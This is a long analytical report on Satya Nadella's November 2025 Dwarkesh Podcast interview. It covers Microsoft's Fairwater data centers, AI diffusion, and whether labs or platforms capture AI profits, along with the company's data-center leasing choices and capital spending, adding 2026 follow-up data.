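# Satya Nadella on Microsoft's AI Buildout, Its Capital Spending and the OpenAI Agreement: The November 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast Interview

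## The interview, the Fairwater data center and Nadella's view of AGI

Satya Nadella is the chief executive of Microsoft, which runs the Azure cloud computing service and first invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2019. On 12 November 2025 the Dwarkesh Podcast released an 87-minute interview with him, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, shared the questioning with Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers. They met Nadella in Atlanta, where he and Scott Guthrie, the head of Microsoft's cloud and AI business, showed them around a new data center called Fairwater 2. Nadella and Dwarkesh Patel had discussed some of the same topics in an earlier episode, *Satya Nadella —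 Microsoft's AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*, on 19 February 2025.

Microsoft and SemiAnalysis both had a commercial interest in the subject. Microsoft announced the Atlanta site on the day the interview came out, so the tour also publicized the launch. SemiAnalysis sells market models to subscribers, and on the same day it released a long and mostly critical report on the company, *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*. In it, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) set out to analyze what they called Microsoft's "fumble", and kept some of the exact numbers for paying clients.

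The interview uses several trade terms. A hyperscaler, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, is a company that runs very large data centers and rents computing, storage and software to many customers. A model lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company whose main product is the AI models it trains. Scaffolding is the software, data access and tools around a model that let it do a particular job, such as checking a spreadsheet. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company pays for lasting assets like buildings and chips. Depreciation is the accounting practice of spreading that cost over the asset's assumed life and charging a share against profit each year.

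### Inside Fairwater 2

The site is in Fayetteville, Georgia, and began operating in October 2025. Guthrie told the visitors that Microsoft has tried to increase its training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months, and that the new building would provide ten times the capacity OpenAI had used to train GPT-5. He said the building contains nearly as much optical networking equipment as all of Azure's data centers had two and a half years earlier. Nadella said it has about five million network connections.

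Training needs so much cabling because the chips update the model together. Each graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computing, handles a slice of the training data and then shares its results with all the others. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, explained in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow link holds up the whole job and leaves the other chips idle. Distance inside the building therefore costs money. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), Guthrie's description of the design, gives this as the reason for stacking the racks on two floors, which shortens the cables. Each rack holds up to 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and uses about 140 kilowatts, and a closed loop of liquid carries the heat away. Microsoft also saved money and construction time by relying on the local grid to power the GPUs, without the on-site generators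 and battery backup that data centers traditionally have.

Another Fairwater building was going up nearby on the same very fast local network, and a dedicated long-distance network runs to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, so that one training job can use all of them at once. Microsoft says it built so far apart because no single place had enough land and power. Dwarkesh Patel asked whether this was a bet on some huge future model that would need two regions to train it. Nadella said the aim was to pool the sites for a large training job, but that the same machines would later generate training data and answer users' requests (inference), since nobody would run one kind of work on them forever.

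Guthrie would not tell his guests how many racks the building holds. A report from Dylan Patel's firm, by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, estimates that each Fairwater pairs a conventional 48-megawatt building for ordinary processors and storage with a two-story GPU building that holds over 150,000 GB200 chips and uses about 300 megawatts, as much as more than 200,000 American households. *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar estimate of 321 megawatts for the first pair of buildings and puts their capital cost at about $12.2 billion. Epoch bases its estimates on satellite and drone images, company disclosures and the size of the cooling equipment.

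In the recording Dwarkesh Patel calls Fairwater 2 the most powerful data center in the world, which was correct at the time. By Epoch AI's count, the site took the lead on 14 October 2025, with computing power equal to about 370,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. It lost the lead on 23 December, about six weeks after the interview, to New Carlisle, an Amazon site that Anthropic uses. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate that gives tenfold growth in about 23 months. The slower end of Microsoft's rule of tenfold growth in 18 to 24 months therefore roughly matches the pace of the whole leading group, and a company building at that pace should expect to hold the record occasionally.

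The order was still changing in late 2026. The 6 November version of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first at 1,037 megawatts. A newer Epoch ranking puts Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, first at 1,246 megawatts. Fairwater Atlanta is fifth at 636 megawatts, even though a second pair of buildings doubled its size in June. Epoch estimates that about four in five of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two is less certain than Atlanta's place well below them. Microsoft's Wisconsin campus has the largest planned size on the list, at 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

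### A tool that takes decades to matter

Dylan Patel opened the interview after the tour by saying that each technological revolution, from the railroads through the internet to the cloud, had gone from discovery to pervasive use faster than the last. Within only three years, he said, AI had led the hyperscalers to plan $500 billion of capex for the following year. Many of the podcast's guests believe this revolution will be the final one, and he asked why Nadella does not talk about it that way.

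Nadella agreed that AI may be the biggest thing since the Industrial Revolution and said he starts from that premise. But he stressed that these are early days, and he also sees AI as a continuation of 70 years of computing. He borrowed a metaphor from Raj Reddy, a Turing Award winner at Carnegie Mellon University, who said AI should be either a guardian angel or a "cognitive amplifier". On that view, AI is a tool. Nadella added that many earlier tools also did things only people had done before, though one can become "very mystical" about such machines.

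Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and labs price their use by the token. Dwarkesh Patel used a hypothetical to avoid the question of definitions. He asked who would earn the difference between cost and value if, in five or twenty years, a machine produced "Satya tokens" that Microsoft's board valued as highly as Satya Nadella's work. Nadella responded by turning to the question of economic growth. He said the Industrial Revolution raised growth only after some 70 years of diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology through the economy. A technology can spread quickly without raising growth, because for growth to appear "the work, the work artifact, and the workflow has to change", and large companies change slowly. He suggested that what once took 70 or 150 years may now take 20 or 25.

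That last figure is as much a hope as a forecast. Nadella himself added "if we're lucky", and within a few sentences the historical comparison changes from 70 years to 150 and then to 200, so the promised speed-up ranges from threefold to tenfold. He accepts Dylan Patel's main point that diffusion is getting faster, but disputes the evidence for it. Half a trillion dollars of capex shows how quickly companies can build the supply, while Nadella's argument is about what customers have to do with it afterwards.

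Nadella had explained the reasoning in more detail in February, when he told Dwarkesh Patel that the real obstacle to deploying AI is process change. He recalled how a multinational made its forecasts before the personal computer. Faxes went around, somebody turned them into an interoffice memo, and people entered the numbers. Spreadsheets and email made this work faster and also changed who did each part of it. He also dismissed companies' own claims to have reached AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% annual growth in the world economy as the test instead.

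Nadella was less definite about AGI itself. Asked whether a machine would ever automate everything a person can do at a computer, he said that such work is not a fixed quantity. An AI may take over his email, and then his job becomes reviewing the three drafts it thinks he should see. He said that AI may take over the reviewing as well, but then there will be a third thing to do. Dwarkesh Patel countered that horses still have their uses, but nobody employs millions of them. The objection is a good one, because a machine that could do everything a person can do at a computer would do the third thing too. Past tools have each left people something new to do, but that doesn't settle what would happen with a machine that did not. Nadella replied that people have prized "cognitive labor" in this narrow sense for only about 200 years and could come to value other work.

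His remaining arguments were about what societies will permit. He argued that courts will not let anyone escape blame by saying that an AI did it, so powerful systems will have to act on authority delegated by a person. He also argued that a democracy would not be stable if capital earned a return and labor did not. Such legal and political constraints could greatly slow the use of AGI without making it any less possible. In November, when Dwarkesh Patel suggested that Nadella expected AGI around 2040, while OpenAI's Sam Altman expected it in about three years, Nadella did not address the date or offer another, and talked instead about how to budget for research.

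Nadella's estimate of 20 to 25 years has a weak point, which Dylan Patel touched on later in the interview while making a case about Office. Patel said the labs are training their models to move companies off old systems, from mainframes to the cloud and from sprawling Excel files to proper databases, work that human programmers could do but at a cost nobody will pay. This work is a large part of the reorganization Nadella has in mind, so if models can do it cheaply, the slow step in his argument gets faster too. Nadella thought people and agents would work side by side for a significant time, and that people would still need to see what the agents produced.

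Nadella described AI as a tool in the November 2025 interview, but his language has since changed. In a June 2026 essay, which Climateer Investing's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026) reproduces, he called the transition "different than any previous platform shift". He wrote that earlier digital systems enhanced what people could do, while this one allows a "cognitive loop" between people and machines, and that the stakes go beyond "some digital tool or system and its use". The essay is still about companies, though, and how they keep learning and setting themselves apart.

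### What businesses reported in 2026

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023, when 3.7% had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the figure at about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to cover any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%, so the later figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. The new series begins in the same two weeks as the interview. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied based on the Census data, reports that 17.3% of all US businesses used AI then and 24.6% did by early October 2026. In the October data charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

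Other counts of AI use are much higher. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI. Yet nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. More than two thirds of them used AI regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year and far below 10% economic growth.

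Between the interview and late November 2026, the computing power of the world's largest AI site roughly quadrupled, by Epoch's estimates, while the share of American businesses using AI rose by about two fifths. Computing power is only a rough guide to what models can do, but Nadella described a similar gap for their abilities. In a blog post at the end of 2025 he wrote of a "model overhang", which Storyboard18 explains as AI's capabilities advancing faster than their effect on the real world.

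So far, the lag he predicted has appeared. This doesn't confirm his estimate of 20 to 25 years, because a ten-year transition would also start slowly, and the executives were answering early in 2026 about years when the models were much weaker. Dylan Patel could point out that adoption rose from under 4% of businesses to about a quarter in three years, which is very fast compared with the 70 years in Nadella's comparison, even if some of the increase came from a reworded question.

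Most of the rest of the interview covered three narrower disputes. The interviewers argued that once models can do days of work unaided, the labs that make them will take most of the profit. Nadella expected competition and freely available models to leave much of it with whoever owns the scaffolding and the data. Dylan Patel thought Microsoft had lost a large business to Oracle and others by slowing its data center construction in 2024, and Nadella said he had not wanted to build for one customer and one generation of chips. The third dispute was over the new agreement with OpenAI. Nadella presented it as seven more years of access to OpenAI's models plus the exclusive right to host its programming interface. The interviewers asked how firm that exclusivity was and what Microsoft would have when the seven years ran out.

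## Whether model labs or the firms around them earn the profits

### The case for the labs

Dwarkesh Patel said the models of late 2025 did tasks that take two minutes, and asked Nadella to imagine models that work alone for half an hour and eventually for days. Patel said a lab could charge perhaps thousands of dollars for such a model, because it would be like a coworker who could use any program a person uses and move a company's files between platforms. It would also need less scaffolding as it improved. He asked why the labs wouldn't then take all the margin, from Office as well as from coding tools.

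The interviewers' main example was coding. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, sells an assistant called GitHub Copilot. According to SemiAnalysis, Copilot was earning about $500 million a year in early 2025 and had no close competitor. By November, Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and the startup product Cursor were each earning around $1 billion a year, and OpenAI's Codex was at $700–800 million. Dylan Patel put the whole market at an annual rate of $5–6 billion, ten times its size a year before, and said Microsoft's share had fallen from near 100% to under 25%.

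By the same figures, Copilot's revenue had doubled. Nadella said he would accept a smaller share of a much larger market, as Microsoft had when computing moved from companies' own servers to the cloud. He also pointed out that rival agents store the code they write on GitHub. GitHub's new Agent HQ feature would let customers run those agents under one subscription, which he compared to cable TV. Dylan Patel replied that GitHub might grow 10 to 20% a year whoever won, while the agents had grown tenfold. This comparison weakens Nadella's whole position, because Microsoft already owned the scaffolding in this market, GitHub and the code editor VS Code, and most of the new revenue still went to others. Some of it went to Cursor, which started without its own model, but the revenue figures do not show how much Cursor pays to the labs.

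Dylan Patel's other evidence was Anthropic's gross margin on inference, the share of revenue left after paying for the computers that run its models. He said it had risen from well below 40% to above 60% during 2025, even though OpenAI, Google and xAI were all competitive by then and there were more Chinese open-weight models than ever. If models were becoming a commodity, that margin should have shrunk.

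### The winner's curse

Nadella conceded that the idea of building a successful company by wrapping software around someone else's model had "probably gotten debunked", and said the argument about who profits could go either way. His own argument starts with Copilot's "auto" setting, one of his favorites, which picks a model to suit each request. He said it could go on to shop around among several models to get a job done. Customers pay for the finished job, so the labs have to compete for each piece of it.

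Nadella thinks there will always be a fairly capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A company that owns the scaffolding also has data on how people work, and it can use that data to train such a model further until it handles most of the tasks. A lab may therefore suffer what Nadella called a "winner's curse". After doing the hard work and making the breakthrough, it is "one copy away" from seeing that breakthrough become a commodity. In auction theory, the winner's curse falls on a bidder who wins by overestimating what the prize is worth. In Nadella's version, the first lab pays for the research, and competitors who copy it can charge less because they didn't have to pay for that research.

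Nadella allowed that a model better than all the others by a "massive distance" would take the whole market. His argument therefore depends largely on how good the copies are and how soon they arrive, and he gave no numbers for either. He also accepted that a lab might have its model write whatever software a customer needs on the spot, in which case scaffolding would be easy to copy too. He said Microsoft would then compete as a model company itself, using its rights to OpenAI's models and its own MAI family.

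Nadella's confidence in open-weight models came partly from his view of governments, which he argued want continuity and will refuse to depend on one supplier. He expected them to demand several models, including an open-weight one to which they could move their data. Dwarkesh Patel offered chips as a counterexample, saying that countries would like to make their own but buy from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC because it is better at making them. Dylan Patel called sovereignty "a bit of a scam" and said that TSMC's plants in Arizona replace no significant share of its production. Nadella replied that the pandemic had shown governments the need for resilience, and that companies would have to build for it even though nobody could move the factories quickly.

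The chip industry shows that a government can want a second supplier for years without getting one of the same quality. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, a May 2026 essay that mostly favors Nadella's side, Garicano and Saa-Requejo proposed that Europe and other middle powers pay for a shared open-weight model one or two steps behind the best. They want it to keep the market competitive and to serve as insurance in case one provider locks in the market or access to the best models is rationed. Nadella, by contrast, assumes the market will always supply an open-weight alternative.

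### Excel Agent and the sale of software to agents

Nadella's example of scaffolding that keeps its value was Excel Agent, which he said would in effect give Excel "an analyst bundled in". Microsoft puts one of OpenAI's GPT models into what he called the middle tier of Office, beneath the user interface, and teaches it to use Excel's own tools. Because Excel Agent has access to the formulas, and not just a picture of the spreadsheet, it can find and correct the formula at fault when it makes a mistake in its reasoning. Microsoft also gives the model written instructions covering what a sophisticated Excel user knows.

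Dwarkesh Patel thought this assumed that models would stay as they were. He argued that a model that used computers as well as people do could, like a person, look inside a cell, or give up on Excel and use another program. Nadella answered that an agent with direct access to the tools costs less because it needs fewer tokens to do its work. He agreed ("100%") when Patel asked whether he meant that an outside company's AI could do the same things with Microsoft's software, only less efficiently.

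That is a much smaller claim than his original one. If integration only saves tokens, it matters less as tokens get cheaper, and it would not stop a customer from leaving Office using a model trained for such migrations.

Nadella's better argument was that agents need more than a model. An agent that works on its own needs a computer, an identity, security, somewhere to store files and a record of what it did, and Microsoft sells all of these. He said that companies building autonomous agents for office work were already asking for Windows 365, a PC that runs in the cloud. Microsoft, which charges per user, could therefore charge per agent as well. He compared this with virtualization, which lets one physical machine act as several servers and led companies to run many more servers.

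The change would also help with a problem Dylan Patel had raised. Traditional software costs almost nothing to supply to one more user, but AI costs money every time somebody uses it, and Microsoft was charging about $20 for Copilot. Nadella expected subscriptions to be sold in tiers, each entitling the customer to a certain amount of use. He recalled that Microsoft had once feared the cloud would make it less profitable, but that the market had then expanded enormously, for example to customers in India who could not previously afford servers.

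Agents will need this infrastructure whichever lab makes the model, so this part of Nadella's case doesn't depend on models becoming a commodity. However, it doesn't establish how much Microsoft can charge. Employees are used to Microsoft's programs and dislike changing them, but that reluctance doesn't apply to agents, so their owners can choose a supplier largely on cost.

### The labs' finances in 2026

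Six months after the interview, Dylan Patel's firm argued the case for the labs much more strongly. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to over $44 billion since the start of the year, and that its inference margin had risen from 38% to over 70%. They wrote that the labs were now capturing all the value in AI, after capturing almost none in 2025.

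Patel told Nadella in November that Anthropic's margin would pass 60% by the end of 2025, but the later article gives it as 38% at the start of 2026. Both describe the same trend, but the timing is in doubt, and so is the strength of his evidence in November.

Most of the improvement came from lower costs. In November 2025 Anthropic cut the price of Opus, then its most capable line of models, by two thirds, to $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but its costs fell further. In SemiAnalysis's benchmark, Nvidia's GB300 system produced about 17 times as many tokens per GPU as the older H100 and cost about 70% more to own and run, so each token cost about a tenth as much. Customers also moved from the cheaper Sonnet models to Opus, so the average price Anthropic received per token rose despite the cut.

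In a competitive market, customers would normally get most of such a saving. Nishball and colleagues argued that this won't happen because open-weight models are still noticeably worse at real knowledge work, regardless of their benchmark scores. They saw very little pressure on Opus from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model priced at $4 per million output tokens. They also argued that computing power is too scarce for any one lab to serve the whole market, so the labs have no need to undercut each other. That protection will last only as long as the scarcity does, and the scarcity also strengthens the labs' suppliers. Nishball and colleagues wrote that TSMC and Nvidia could charge much more than they do.

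Garicano and Saa-Requejo thought the labs were making the wrong bet. Facebook's users stay because their friends are there, but nothing similar ties a company to a language model. The company sends tokens and gets tokens back, and it can switch suppliers by changing a setting. Cheap open-weight models therefore limit what the labs can charge. They cited MiniMax M2.5, which cost $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

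That example can also support the other side. Opus cost about 22 times as much and sold in enormous quantities, which would be hard to explain if customers thought the two were close substitutes. One commenter on the essay, who had co-written a proposal for a European AI laboratory that the essay cites, pointed to a US government evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro as a sign that open models were falling further behind.

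Garicano and Saa-Requejo were more persuasive about what happens to the labs' money afterwards. Anthropic had just told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which matches SemiAnalysis's annual figure, and its first operating profit, of about $559 million. That profit is 5% of revenue, although Anthropic keeps over 70% of revenue after paying for inference, and the company expected to return to losses later in the year. A lab that stops spending on the next model gets overtaken, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The essay compares this with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, put all its scanner revenue into staying ahead, and by 1980 needed rescuing.

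The evidence to mid-2026 went against Nadella on whether models had become a commodity, because commodity suppliers do not usually widen their margins while their sales quadruple. Whether the labs will keep the money is less clear. A company that spends a large margin on growth is better off than one with no margin to spend, but only if it keeps its lead when the spending slows. Companies like Microsoft would not get all the money the labs failed to keep. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect much of it to reach customers through low prices, and the rest to go to chip suppliers and to organizations that manage to reorganize their work around AI.

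### One model that learns every job

Dwarkesh Patel's most serious objection concerned continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from its work after release. He said human workers are valuable because of what they have learned on the job, which each of them has to learn separately. Copies of one AI model, he argued, could work in every occupation at once and pool what they learned. The leading lab's model could then do every job in the economy, and Microsoft could not replace it with a rival model that lacked those skills.

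Nadella agreed that if one model is the most widely used, sees all the data and learns continuously, "that's game set match and you shut shop". But he denied that this would happen in all fields, countries, market segments and product categories at once. His evidence was that programmers were already using a growing number of models, much as companies use different databases for different purposes. However, the coding models of 2025 did not learn continuously, so their variety is weak evidence about a market in which models do.

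Nadella's answer does not show that he disbelieves in AGI, even though a truly general model ought to be able to learn everything. He was predicting how many models would share the market, and several companies could each own a model that can do the full range of human work. People are general intelligences too, and employers still want different people for different jobs. In the same interview he said he was optimistic that scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more computing power and data, would keep holding. He also wanted Microsoft to be ready for the "five, six, seven, eight breakthroughs" still needed on the way to superintelligence.

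A better reason to doubt that one model will know everything is that labs may not be allowed to combine what their models learn from different customers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that the data that would improve a model at work is usually on the customer's own servers, under contracts that bar the lab from training on it. They make a partial exception for coding, where a lab might benefit as Google once did in search, when more searches improved the results and so attracted further searches.

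By November 2026 Nadella was treating the danger as much more real. When reporters at Microsoft's Ignite conference asked him about Anthropic's growing range of office products, he warned about a single model taking over the economy, according to a report in The Verge quoted at length in Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026). He called himself "AGI-pilled" about the effect on the economy and asked, "If intelligence has network effects, what is the future of a firm?" The model could become a healthcare company or a bank, he said, and everyone else would end up as "some affiliate of Anthropic". A year earlier, asked nearly the same question, he had said four times that he did not think this would happen.

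### Token capital and the routing of work

Between those two interviews, Nadella set out what he thought companies should do about it. His June 2026 essay on the "cognitive loop" between people and machines, *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, divides a company's assets into human capital (the knowledge and judgment of its people) and token capital (its AI capability). Lockwood, in *Satya Nadella*, quotes its central advice to build "a learning loop on top of models" so that both kinds of capital grow together. Nadella wrote that a company can hand over a task or even a whole job, but never its learning. According to Paul's (2026) summary in *'Human capital is...'*, a company should be able to replace its general-purpose model and keep everything it has learned.

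This directly answers Dwarkesh Patel's scenario. The continual learning still happens, but inside each company, and it belongs to that company. Xu Chao (许超) describes how this would work in *微软CEO纳德拉*, a Chinese account of a talk Nadella gave at Stanford. A company writes private tests based on its own work and sets up an environment where any model, open-weight or not, can be trained. Microsoft 365 would help by observing how employees carry out a process, such as bringing in a new hire, and generating tests from that. Nadella warned in the talk that a company which only consumes general models may be unable to sustain its value.

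The proposal suits Microsoft very well. In *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?*, Battelle (2026) notes that under it every company would rely on suppliers like Microsoft for what Nadella called "hill climbing machines", and that Microsoft had used the same phrase shortly before to launch new models of its own. Battelle also quotes Nadella as saying that if a few models take all the value, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". In November 2025 Nadella had mostly relied on competition to prevent that outcome, so counting on politics to forbid it suggests he had less faith in the market.

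In *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, published on 6 December, Nadella (2026) argues that a company should buy only as much intelligence as a task is worth. He draws on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that people should search for information only until the cost of further searching exceeds the likely gain. Nadella, who writes that he has never picked a model himself, proposes using small, fast classifiers, which he calls decision engines. These would judge how hard each task is and send difficult ones to the best models and routine ones to cheaper models.

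His example is a system that Unilever built with Microsoft's help to process trade claims. The team used a leading lab's model to set up a benchmark and collect records of the work. They then tuned open-weight models on this material until the results were comparable, at what Nadella calls a fraction of the cost. This is a small example of the winner's curse, since the team used the lab's model for the exploratory work but the lab lost the routine business. Nadella gives no figures for the saving, and he is describing his own company's project. His general point is still fair, because processing a claim doesn't get harder when a lab releases a better model.

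Anthropic's customers moved in the other direction in early 2026, from Sonnet to the more expensive Opus. Companies can do both at once, moving routine tasks to cheaper models while giving expensive ones work that no model could do before. The labs' income then depends on whether such new work appears faster than old work becomes routine.

Microsoft's own products provide evidence for both sides. In June 2026 Fortune's *Microsoft moves to remain AI's center of gravity* described the company as playing catch-up with rivals including Google and Anthropic. According to Nadella, by December GitHub Copilot Fusion, a version of Microsoft's coding assistant that combines several models, had topped an index of coding agents compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The index ranks performance, so it doesn't show whether Microsoft won back any of the market it lost in 2025. Copilot Cowork,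 which carries out longer office tasks, is weaker evidence that Microsoft can easily switch between models. In a note to Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, the interviewer reported finding no documentation that Cowork could run on any models except Anthropic's.

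## How much to build, when, and for which customers

In 2023 Microsoft was leasing and building data centers far faster than its rivals. Dylan Patel told Nadella that the company had been on course to pass Amazon as the largest provider of computing infrastructure in 2026 or 2027. He asked why, in the second half of 2024, it gave up many of the sites it had planned to lease.

### The slowdown of 2024

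According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Microsoft alone leased nearly as much data center capacity in the third quarter of 2023 as the whole North American market had in 2022. At its peak, it held over 60% of the capacity that hyperscalers had leased in advance. Microsoft froze new leasing after the second quarter of 2024, and by November 2025 its share was below 25%. It also dropped non-binding letters of intent for several gigawatts and stopped work on about 950 megawatts of its own construction. Oracle, Meta, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon were among the companies that took the sites.

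Before the slowdown, Patel's firm forecast that Microsoft would have 12–13 gigawatts by 2028. By the time of the interview, the firm had lowered its forecast to about 9.5 gigawatts, a drop of 2.5 to 3.5. Patel used the upper figure, which is about ten times the power the firm estimates for one pair of Fairwater buildings.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues attribute the retreat to "tepidness and a lack of belief in AI", but also to slow construction. More than two years after breaking ground in Wisconsin, Microsoft still had nothing running there. Oracle broke ground in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024 and had machines working by September 2025. OpenAI wanted computing power quickly and went to whoever could supply it. By their account, Microsoft lost some of OpenAI's business before Nadella could turn it down.

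### What Oracle gained

Patel said Oracle would grow from a fifth of Microsoft's size to larger than Microsoft by the end of 2027, at a gross margin of 35%. "You've created a hyperscaler now by refusing this business," he told Nadella.

His firm's report estimates how much gross profit Microsoft gave up by refusing. Oracle had signed over $420 billion of contracts with OpenAI in twelve months, which the report expects to yield about $150 billion in gross profit, or $30 billion a year over a typical five-year term. An extra $30 billion would have raised Microsoft's fiscal 2025 gross profit of $194 billion by about 15%. The report gives the increase as "over 18%", which would require about $35 billion a year.

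Even 15% is a lot to give up, but Oracle had not earned this money yet. It still had to build most of the capacity, OpenAI had to find the cash to pay for it, and gross profit excludes the interest on anything Oracle borrows. The report also concedes that if Microsoft had taken all these contracts, OpenAI would have supplied close to half of Azure's revenue within a few years. It puts Oracle's return on the capital invested in AI at 20%, compared with 35–40% for Microsoft as a whole, but Microsoft's figure is raised by older software businesses that need little capital. Without OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, Microsoft's AI business earns a return not much higher than Oracle's, according to the report.

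### Nadella's reasons

Nadella wished Oracle well and said that Microsoft rents capacity from it. He described two businesses. One is bare metal, renting out machines with few or none of the cloud company's other services, usually to a handful of labs. The other serves many smaller customers, who need storage and databases as well as AI chips, and he expected much of Microsoft's margin to come from those additional services. He was willing to do some bare-metal business, but didn't want it to crowd out the other.

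He also thought that any company big enough to fill a hyperscaler's data centers would end up building its own. "We didn't want to just be a hoster for one company," he said, arguing that a company in that position should merge with its customer. Two weeks earlier he had told analysts that each time Microsoft turned down some business, "the day after, I feel better", according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. But Microsoft had just accepted a $250 billion commitment from OpenAI, so he objected only to one customer making up too much of the business.

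Nadella wanted a "fungible fleet", meaning data centers that can switch between training and serving users, and between models and customers. Designing a building around one model is risky because a change in how labs design their models could make the building's network useless. It is also risky to design around a single generation of chips, because Nvidia had started replacing its chips faster, and each new generation changes how much power a rack draws and how it has to be cooled. Nadella asked whether he wanted to overbuild by 3.5 gigawatts in 2027 or spread that capacity over 2027 and 2028. He did not want to be stuck with "four or five years of depreciation on one generation".

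That is a good reason to buy chips gradually, but a weaker reason to give up sites. On Microsoft's July 2026 earnings call, Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said that land and buildings are a smaller part of the cost and that Microsoft can delay filling them with chips. It could have done the same with the sites it let go in 2024. An empty building has to meet the cooling needs of the chips installed later, but land and a power connection are useful for any generation of chips.

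Location was another reason. Patel pointed out that a few milliseconds of delay matter less as AI tasks stretch from seconds to hours, so a remote site with spare power should do as well as one near a city. Nadella agreed that the layout of data centers would have to change, but said the law limits how much it can. Under Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, the company can't simply send a European customer's request to Texas and back, even when nobody is waiting for the answer. An agent may also need its database close by. Nadella wanted to build in Europe, India and the United Arab Emirates.

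The slowdown extended beyond Texas and the United States. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues list Britain, the Nordic countries, India, Japan, Australia and Latin America among the places where Microsoft dropped plans. Some of those sites may have been badly placed for other reasons, but a wish to spread capacity around the world doesn't explain why Microsoft gave it up in so many countries at once.

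Dwarkesh Patel doubted that the smaller customers would stay with Azure. If models keep getting smarter, he said, companies might do business through OpenAI or Anthropic, and the labs would be the ones needing bare metal. Nadella answered, much as he had about agents, that a real application also needs a database, storage and ordinary computing, which Azure sells together with many labs' models.

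Microsoft's later figures suggest that those customers are real. In the fiscal year to June 2026, nearly 90% of its $214 billion in cloud revenue came from outside the leading labs, but that total includes Office subscriptions. The labs accounted for a little over $21 billion, which would be about a fifth of Azure's $100 billion. Azure looked much weaker in the market for AI computing at the time of the interview. After talking to more than 140 buyers, SemiAnalysis concluded that Azure was not a significant supplier of managed clusters, the ready-to-use groups of GPUs that AI startups want. Its large clusters seemed to go straight to OpenAI.

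### Renting what it had not built

Dylan Patel then asked why Microsoft couldn't also have built the 3.5 gigawatts and kept them for Azure, Microsoft 365 and GitHub Copilot, without giving any to OpenAI. This is a harder question than the one about Oracle, because the capacity wouldn't depend on a single customer. Nadella answered that he might want the capacity somewhere else or a year later, and that he preferred steady construction to a burst followed by a long break.

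Patel found that hard to reconcile with the deals Microsoft had signed in the previous few weeks to rent capacity from Iris Energy, Nebius and Lambda. These are neoclouds, newer and smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. "It's fine for us," Nadella said, explaining that once Microsoft can see the demand, it will lease buildings, have them built to order or rent GPUs. He also invited neoclouds to sell through Azure's marketplace, where their customers would buy storage and databases from Microsoft.

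Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call renting from a neocloud the worst of Microsoft's options, because the neocloud takes its own profit before Microsoft can resell the machines. In return for the extra cost, a company that rents for a few years leaves the owner with the risk that nobody will want the chips afterwards, which is the risk Nadella said he was avoiding. But the company also has to wait for the owner to deliver, and by October 2026 late deliveries were holding Microsoft back.

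### Spending ahead of demand

The interviewers raised most of the worries that lead people to call AI a bubble, though nobody in the interview argued that it was one. Microsoft's capital spending had roughly tripled in two years. Patel said that other hyperscalers were borrowing, including Meta, which had borrowed $20 billion for a site in Louisiana, and that everyone's free cash flow was "going to zero". Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, less what it pays for property and equipment.

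Microsoft's free cash flow has stayed positive. According to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q3*, operations brought in $127.5 billion in the nine months to March 2026 and the company spent $80.1 billion on property and equipment, leaving about $47 billion. In the same period a year earlier, it had $46 billion left. Spending rose by more than two thirds, but cash from operations rose enough to cover the increase. With the $19.6 billion that Microsoft reported for April to June, free cash flow for the fiscal year was about $67 billion.

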